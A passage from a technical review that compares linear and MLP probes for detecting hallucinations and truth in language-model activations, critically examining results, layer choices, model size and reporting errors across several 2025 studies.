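Training both kinds of probe only on answers followed by "True" would help separate these explanations. The label would then be plain correctness, with no XOR, so if the MLP kept its lead, the XOR could not be the reason. Bhandari and colleagues trained MLPs on plain correctness, using the activation at the end of the answer with no appended word. These MLPs scored 0.769 for Gemma, 0.752 for Llama and 0.615 for Qwen. The linear probes for this task appear only in plots of validation scores, and two of the three LDA probes had just 20,000 training examples, so we lack the most important comparison, between MLPs and linear probes on plain correctness.

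### Transfer to other questions

Bhandari and colleagues also tested the probes, without retraining, on answers to questions from HaluEval and from PopQA, a set of questions about obscure people and things. The best linear probe in each cell below is whichever one, including LDA with tuned shrinkage, did best on that test.

| Model | HaluEval, best linear | HaluEval, MLP | PopQA, best linear | PopQA, MLP |
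|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2b-it | 0.703 | 0.745 | 0.558 | 0.653 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.640 | 0.710 | 0.670 | 0.678 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.671 | 0.678 | 0.672 | 0.573 |

The MLP led in five of the six tests, although two of those leads were below 0.01. The exception was Qwen on PopQA, where the difference-of-means probe beat the MLP by 0.099. That result is strange because the same probe scored only 0.541 on the TriviaQA validation questions, so nobody choosing a probe by validation score would have picked it. But LDA and logistic regression also beat the MLP on this test.

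The labels may be part of the problem. When a PopQA question contains an ambiguous name, the models often ask which person the user means, and the fuzzy text matching counts this as a wrong answer. These requests make up 15.6% of Qwen's PopQA answers, compared with about 1% on TriviaQA. They can't fully explain the problem, because Llama asks even more often (21.7%) and its MLP was still slightly ahead.

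The appended word seems to help with transfer. MLPs trained with it beat those trained on plain correctness in five of the same six tests, by as much as 0.11 for Gemma on PopQA. The two sets of MLPs also use activations from different tokens, so the gain may not come entirely from the labels.

### Errors in addition

In arithmetic, an answer's correctness again depends on whether two things agree, here the digit the model is about to write and the true digit, and researchers can see both. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) gave the 2-billion-parameter chat version of Gemma 2 sums such as "327+471=". They took the activation at the equals sign, just before the model answered, and used it to predict whether the first digit of the answer would be right.

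The first probes predicted each digit separately. In the last few layers, logistic regression with one weight vector per digit and an MLP with 512 hidden units both identified the digit in the model's own answer about 92% of the time. Both also identified the correct digit more than 90% of the time, even though the model got half of the sums wrong.

They then built several error detectors. One predicts an error when two logistic regressions output different digits. Another is a single MLP trained to predict directly whether the model's answer is correct. Most detectors exceeded 90% accuracy, and the single MLP did best. With about 240 test sums, the standard error of such an accuracy is nearly two percentage points, so small differences are weak evidence that one detector is better than another.

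The pair of logistic regressions does well even though its only nonlinear steps are choosing the most likely digits and comparing them. A single MLP can learn the whole procedure. Sun and colleagues did not test a single linear detector, which would have shown whether the model also stores the result of the comparison.

They checked whether an MLP could be doing the addition itself. At layer 5, MLPs could identify the digits of both numbers being added with 88% to 100% accuracy, but they could not identify the first digit of the total until much later layers. The MLPs evidently didn't learn to add from 560 training examples. This is some evidence that a small MLP won't learn a complicated computation, but it might still learn an XOR of two yes-or-no features, which is far simpler than addition.

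### Fabricated names and dates in longer text

A detector for longer answers has to identify which words are wrong. To label such words, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, had language models write detailed factual texts. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web for every name, date and citation and marked those it could not confirm. The labels are noisy. A person who independently checked 50 of them agreed with 42. The paper's linear probes reached an AUROC of 0.87 on texts by Llama-3.3-70B.

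Liang and Wang (2025), in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, replaced the linear probe with an MLP and reported large improvements. Their MLP scores every token from its activation in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, taken by default from a layer about 95% of the way through the model. It has several layers of ReLU or GELU units, but the paper doesn't give the layer sizes. The baselines are a linear probe and two measures of the model's uncertainty about the next token. Neither uncertainty measure did usefully better than chance.

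Qwen wrote the two LongFact test sets. Llama-3.1-8B wrote the answers in the other two, so for Qwen those are supplied text.

| Test set | Accuracy, linear | Accuracy, MLP | Recall at 10% false alarms, linear | Recall at 10% false alarms, MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 90.2% | 95.3% | 0.689 | 0.702 |
| LongFact, augmented | 88.9% | 94.0% | 0.610 | 0.640 |
| HealthBench | 96.5% | 95.5% | 0.735 | 0.770 |
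| TriviaQA | 83.4% | 92.2% | 0.173 | 0.689 |

The paper also lists an AUROC for each probe, but every one is identical to the accuracy to four decimal places, so one of the two columns must be a copy. The precision and recall show which. Recall is the share of hallucinated tokens that a probe flags, and precision is the share of flagged tokens that are really hallucinated. If a fraction p of all tokens is hallucinated, then

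error rate = p × [(1 − recall) + recall × (1/precision − 1)]

On HealthBench, the linear probe has a recall of 0.380, a precision of 0.396 and an error rate of 3.52%, which together imply that the share of positive examples, p, is 2.9%. The MLP has a recall of 0.490, a precision of 0.323 and an error rate of 4.51%, which also imply 2.9%. The shared column must therefore be accuracy, so the paper has no usable AUROC for either probe.

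Accuracy is a poor measure when so few tokens are hallucinated. A detector that never flagged anything would be 97.1% accurate on HealthBench, better than both probes. On the augmented LongFact set, the MLP's accuracy is five points higher than the linear probe's, mainly because it flags far fewer tokens. It catches only 7.8% of the hallucinated tokens, compared with 58.0% for the linear probe.

Recall at a fixed rate of false alarms is a fairer comparison, since it doesn't depend on each probe's threshold. By this measure, the MLP gained only 0.013 and 0.029 on the texts that Qwen wrote. The large gain on TriviaQA may come from another copying error, because the MLP's score there, 0.6891, is exactly the linear probe's score on LongFact. The paper also says precision on TriviaQA rose by more than 270%, but a rise from 11.8% to 38.9% is 230%, or 27 percentage points.

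Even the MLP's small gains may not come from its hidden layers. Liang and Wang trained the MLP with a four-part loss and don't say whether they used the same loss for the linear probe. This could matter a great deal, because in their own tests, removing the part that concentrates on hard examples lowered the MLP's score by 0.372. They also describe Qwen as frozen, yet they mention adapters (small trainable additions to a model) and report that Qwen's error in predicting text fell faster with the MLP than with the linear probe, which couldn't happen if the model were frozen. If they did train adapters, the two probes received different activations, and the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the boundary's shape.

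### Whether generated answers need a different kind of probe

Lee and colleagues found that an MLP tied with logistic regression on supplied answers. They suggest that Liang and Wang got a different result because their probes score every token of free-form text, rather than giving a single score to a whole answer written by someone else. This is plausible, but Liang and Wang's numbers have problems, so there may be no disagreement to explain.

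Lee and colleagues support the distinction with a small pilot on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using 817 TruthfulQA examples (447 factual and 370 hallucinated). On supplied answers, their best probe reached an AUROC of 0.943. They then used the difference of means from the supplied answers to score answers the model had generated, and the AUROC was 0.477, about one standard error below chance. This direction was nearly perpendicular to the difference of means for the generated answers, with a cosine similarity of −0.095.

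The pilot gives reason to doubt that a detector trained on benchmark answers will work on a chatbot, but it doesn't show that generated answers need a nonlinear probe. Lee and colleagues transferred a single direction, and they report no linear probe or MLP trained on the generated answers. The collapse also isn't specific to generated text, since their directions for different sets of supplied answers were almost as far from parallel. The 0.943 appears to come from logistic regression, a stronger probe than the difference of means.

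A fairer test trains both probes on a model's own answers, labeled simply as right or wrong. *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* did this for questions about a passage. The MLP's average gain over the linear probe was 0.008, excluding conditions with very few faithful answers. This is far below the gains Bhandari and colleagues found. The two studies don't directly conflict, though, because an answer taken from a passage may produce different activations from one recalled from memory.

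In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied models that write long chains of reasoning and often reach several answers before settling on one. They split each chain into pieces at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", and used Gemini 2.0 Flash to label the answer in each piece as correct or incorrect. They trained probes on the last layer's activation at the end of each piece, for six models and four sets of problems in mathematics and logic.

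Zhang and colleagues tried 216 settings for each of the 24 combinations. A third of these settings had no hidden layer, and the rest had one with 16 or 32 units. For each combination, they kept the smallest probe among the ten settings with the highest validation accuracy. This probe was linear in 15 of the 24 cases, and they conclude that correctness is easy to extract linearly.

Zhang and colleagues' selection rule favours that conclusion, because it picks a linear probe if even one of the ten best settings is linear. In the other nine cases, all ten had a hidden layer. If the hidden layer made no difference, that would happen only about 2% of the time, or in roughly half a case out of 24. This isn't a formal test, since similar settings tend to get similar scores, but a small hidden layer may have helped on some of these problems. However, the random split seems to put pieces of the same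 chain in both the training and validation sets, so an MLP could score better by recognising the problem. Zhang and colleagues don't report test scores for the linear and nonlinear probes side by side, so the size of any gain is unknown.

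## Which layers and models show a gain

Most of the gains reported so far come from one layer of each model, usually the layer where a probe scored best. The MLP's lead may be larger at some other layer, as these made-up AUROCs show:

| Layer | Linear probe | MLP | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.70 | +0.10 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.85 | +0.05 |
| 16 | 0.92 | 0.93 | +0.01 |
| 30 | 0.88 | 0.89 | +0.01 |

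Both probes do best at layer 16, but the MLP's lead is largest at layer 4. Someone building a detector would use layer 16 and gain only 0.01 from using the MLP. The lead at layer 4 matters for the question of whether the model ever represents truth in a form that a linear probe can't detect. Most papers report only the best layers.

If the two probes peak at different layers, the measured gain also depends on where researchers compare them. Let M(ℓ) and L(ℓ) be the AUROCs of the MLP and the linear probe at layer ℓ. If the MLP is best at layer a and the linear probe at layer b, then

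M(a) − L(a) ≥ M(a) − L(b) ≥ M(b) − L(b)

Comparing the probes at the linear probe's best layer, as Lee and colleagues did, gives the smallest of these three gains, and comparing them at the MLP's best layer gives the largest. Aiersilan and Bhandari and colleagues let each probe use its own best layer, which gives a gain in between.

### Where each kind of probe scores best

Both kinds of probe usually do best at layers near the middle of the model or somewhat later. In the rows below, Aiersilan's results cover TruthfulQA, HaluEval and FEVER, and Bhandari and colleagues' linear probe is LDA.

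| Study | Model | Layers in the model | Best for linear probe | Best for MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aiersilan | Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 13–17 | 14–17 |
| Aiersilan | Mistral-7B | 32 | 14–18 | 15–18 |
| Aiersilan | Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 19–20 | 19–25 |
| Lee and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 12–14 | not searched |
| Lee and colleagues | Mistral-7B | 32 | 14–16 | not searched |
| Lee and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 18 | not searched |
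| Bhandari and colleagues | Gemma-2-2b-it | 26 | 14 | 14 |
| Bhandari and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | 16 | 14 |
| Bhandari and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | 11 | 20 |

Small differences between these layer numbers mean little, because scores often barely change near the peak. On HaluEval, Aiersilan's MLP for Llama stays at about 0.998 from block 12 to block 24. For Qwen, the MLP peaks at block 25 with 0.998, and the linear probe peaks at block 19 with 0.997. Aiersilan estimates that using one fixed block per model would lower AUROC by at most 0.02.

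Bhandari and colleagues also trained MLPs on plain correctness, using the activation at the end of the answer. These did best at layers 13, 12 and 10 for Gemma, Llama and Qwen, earlier than the MLPs that used the appended "True" or "False". That order makes sense, because the activation at the appended word can only draw on what earlier layers have already worked out about the answer. (Layer 10 was the earliest they tried, so the true peak for Qwen may be earlier still.)

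In *How Context Shapes Truth*, probe accuracy was low in the early layers and usually peaked in the middle ones. The study also pushed activations along the difference of means to flip the model's answers, which worked best between layers 12 and 15 in Llama-3.1-8B. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) tested linear probes on 16 models and found that the truth signal was often concentrated in the third quarter of the layers.

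Lee and colleagues measured how much a poor choice of layer costs. These are AUROCs for logistic regression, averaged over their three base models:

| Layer used | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | FaithDial |
|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter of the way through | 0.855 | 0.941 | 0.934 |
| Middle | 0.924 | 0.954 | 0.946 |
| Three quarters of the way through | 0.917 | 0.949 | 0.936 |
| Last | 0.895 | 0.936 | 0.917 |
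| Best | 0.940 | 0.961 | 0.954 |

In one study, moving a linear probe from the last layer to the best one raised its AUROC by 0.025 to 0.045, while replacing it with an MLP at the best layer never added more than 0.001. Averaging the predictions of five linear probes from neighbouring layers helped slightly more than the MLP did, with an average gain of 0.002 over the best single layer.

The distance between the two class averages is a poor guide to the best layer. Aiersilan divided this distance by the spread within each class, and the ratio was highest at block 0 in six of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. Block 0 comes before the model has moved information between tokens, so the activation at the last token encodes only that token. Aiersilan attributes these early peaks to word identity rather than truth.

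### Why a gain might shrink with depth

A probe's hidden layer helps only if the language model hasn't already done the same computation. Each block of the model contains a nonlinear network, so a combination that needs an MLP probe at one layer can become a feature that a linear probe can read at a later layer.

Negated statements show how this could work. As before, let f be +1 if the mentioned fact holds and −1 if it doesn't, and let p be +1 if the statement is affirmative and −1 if it is negated. The statement's truth is then τ = fp. Suppose the activation at some layer has three coordinates: f, p, and aτ plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. The coefficient a is zero in the early layers and grows as later blocks combine the fact with the word "not".

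An MLP can multiply f and p itself, so its AUROC is 1 at every one of these layers. A linear probe gets no help from f or p and can use only the third coordinate, where true and false statements are 2a apart on average. Its AUROC is therefore Φ(√2·a), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution:

| a | Linear probe | MLP | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 1.000 | +0.500 |
| 0.25 | 0.638 | 1.000 | +0.362 |
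| 0.5 | 0.760 | 1.000 | +0.240 |
| 1 | 0.921 | 1.000 | +0.079 |
| 2 | 0.998 | 1.000 | +0.002 |

The gain almost disappears even though f and p remain just as easy to read.

The gain should also be near zero at the very start of the model, where the last token's activation contains neither f nor p. It should then rise once both features reach the last token, and fall as the model combines them. The measurements in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* fit this fall, since the fact was more prominent than the statement's truth at layer 7 but not in the middle layers. The gain could rise again near the end of the model if the last layers discard the combined feature while preparing to predict the next token.

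*How Context Shapes Truth* compared the direction from false to true in prompts with and without background text. The two directions were roughly perpendicular in the early layers, then converged. They were closest near layer 15 in Llama and Mistral, and at layers 20 to 25 in the smaller Qwen and SmolLM models. This isn't evidence for a nonlinear gain in the early layers, because a linear probe can handle two perpendicular directions by using their sum. The early directions may also be mostly noise, since the probes did poorly in those layers and directions estimated mostly from noise are nearly perpendicular when activations have thousands of coordinates.

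### Whether the measured gain shrinks

Aiersilan trained both kinds of probe at every block and found no visible gain from the MLP in the early blocks. In all 12 combinations of model and dataset, the curves for the linear probe and the MLP rise, level off and dip slightly at the end in almost the same way.

This is fairly weak evidence about the early layers. The scores appear only as plots, where a gap of 0.01 or 0.02 is easy to miss. With 80 test items, the standard error of an AUROC near 0.7 is about 0.06, almost twice the error near 0.91. An MLP may also fail to learn a combination such as f times p from only 280 training examples. *How Context Shapes Truth* also doesn't mention any range of layers where the MLP scored higher.

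Lee and colleagues give numbers for two depths, averaged over instruction-tuned versions of their three models (λ is the size of the penalty on the weights):

| Probe | Last layer | Best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, λ = 1 | 0.889 | 0.935 |
| Logistic regression, λ = 1,000 | 0.921 | 0.957 |
| MLP on all coordinates | 0.908 | 0.950 |

The penalty matters as much at the last layer as at the best one, and it affects the apparent gain far more than the choice between these two layers. The paper lists the last-layer linear probe as "SEP", a method that normally predicts how much a model's sampled answers differ in meaning. This probe probably used truth labels instead, because its score of 0.921 is close to the 0.916 that ordinary logistic regression averaged at the last layer of the base models.

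Bhandari and colleagues tested probes on labels that depend on both the answer and an appended word. The MLP beat every linear probe at every layer from 10 onward. They did not extract activations from earlier layers, which make up more than a third of the Gemma and Llama models, so their results can't show whether the lead was larger there.

The gap at each layer appears only in plots, but the inequality above limits how large or small it can be at some layers. On the validation questions for Llama, the MLP's AUROC peaked at 0.763 at layer 14, and LDA's peaked at 0.656 at layer 16, so the gap must be at least 0.107 at layer 14 and at most 0.107 at layer 16. For Qwen, the gap must be at least 0.096 at layer 20. For Gemma, both probes peaked at layer 14, where the gap was 0.046.

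If the MLP's lead over the linear probe lasts through the later layers, this suggests that the models never fully combine the two features. This is plausible because the task is so artificial. Computing whether an appended "True" fits the answer may not be useful to a model that has just answered a trivia question, so the later blocks may never produce a result that a linear probe can read.

### Model size

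Marks and Tegmark found that true and false statements separated less clearly in the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2 than in the two larger ones. If larger models store truth more linearly, an MLP's advantage over a linear probe should be smaller in those models.

Lee and colleagues ran the broadest test of size, with 25 models from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. These are some of their AUROCs for logistic regression at the best layer of instruction-tuned models:

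| Model | Parameters | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | FaithDial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 | 0.5 billion | 0.865 | 0.926 | 0.910 |
| Llama-3.2 | 1 billion | 0.890 | 0.938 | 0.930 |
| Llama-3.2 | 3 billion | 0.931 | 0.960 | 0.947 |
| Llama-3.1 | 8 billion | 0.953 | 0.970 | 0.953 |
| Qwen2.5 | 14 billion | 0.967 | 0.972 | 0.958 |
| Qwen2.5 | 32 billion | 0.969 | 0.968 | 0.959 |
| Llama-3.1 | 70 billion | 0.979 | 0.965 | 0.969 |

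The increase within each model family is nearly monotonic, although the paper describes it as monotonic. Of the 42 steps from one instruction-tuned model to the next larger one in the same family, three show a decline, none larger than 0.005.

These results cover only linear probes, so they don't show how the nonlinear gain changes with model size. On TruthfulQA, an MLP could add at most 0.021 to the linear probe's score for the largest model, the 70-billion-parameter Llama, compared with 0.135 for the smallest Qwen. The smallest Qwen may score lower because it learned fewer of the answers, in which case an MLP would do no better, so its low score doesn't show that it stores truth nonlinearly.

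Larger models also tend to have longer activations, and some of the improvement with model size could come from the extra coordinates this gives a linear probe. Among the models in *How Context Shapes Truth*, activations range from 2,048 numbers in the 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3 to 5,120 in a 12-billion-parameter Mistral.

Two studies offer indirect evidence consistent with a gain that shrinks as models improve. Bhandari and colleagues found large gains in models with only 2 to 3 billion parameters, and they suggest repeating their tests on larger ones. When Bao and colleagues tested negated statements, the differences between an MLP and three linear probes became negligible from Llama-2-13B-chat upward. However, the studies used different labels, and neither measured the gain across sizes of one model family on otherwise identical data. Training MLPs on the activations from Lee and colleagues'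 25 models would be a much better test.

### Human feedback and distillation

A model's training may matter as well as its size. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) say in their abstract that nonlinear probes may be necessary for some models trained with human feedback or by distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another.

The study's evidence for this is only indirect, because it uses only linear probes. It can show where a linear probe performs poorly, but not that an MLP would do better. A linear probe can also perform poorly because the model doesn't know the facts, and two of the three datasets cover difficult material (what drugs treat and what rare words mean).

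Linear probes can perform very differently on the same model. One study sorted statements into true, false and "neither", with the last group covering invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". On word definitions in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a probe based on the difference of means recognised only 7% of the "neither" statements, while the study's own method, which combines three linear probes and has no hidden layer, recognised 98%.

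The three-way task can also require a curved boundary where the usual task doesn't. If "neither" statements lay midway between true and false ones along a single direction, a flat boundary would still separate true from false, but no single flat boundary could separate the "neither" statements from both.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's 2026 version of *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, accepted at EMNLP, drops the claim about nonlinear probes from its abstract. The new abstract stresses that common probes often fail to find a reliable truth direction and sometimes do worse than asking the model directly.

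Aiersilan trained MLPs on compressed versions of three of the same 16 chat models and found a gain of at most 0.010. Bhandari and colleagues tested a fourth model, Llama-3.2-3B, and found a gain of 0.076, but their XOR-type labels could explain it.

In Lee and colleagues' results, instruction tuning raised the linear probe's AUROC in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset. The MLP did no better than the linear probe before or after tuning, so there is no sign here that tuning made a nonlinear probe necessary.
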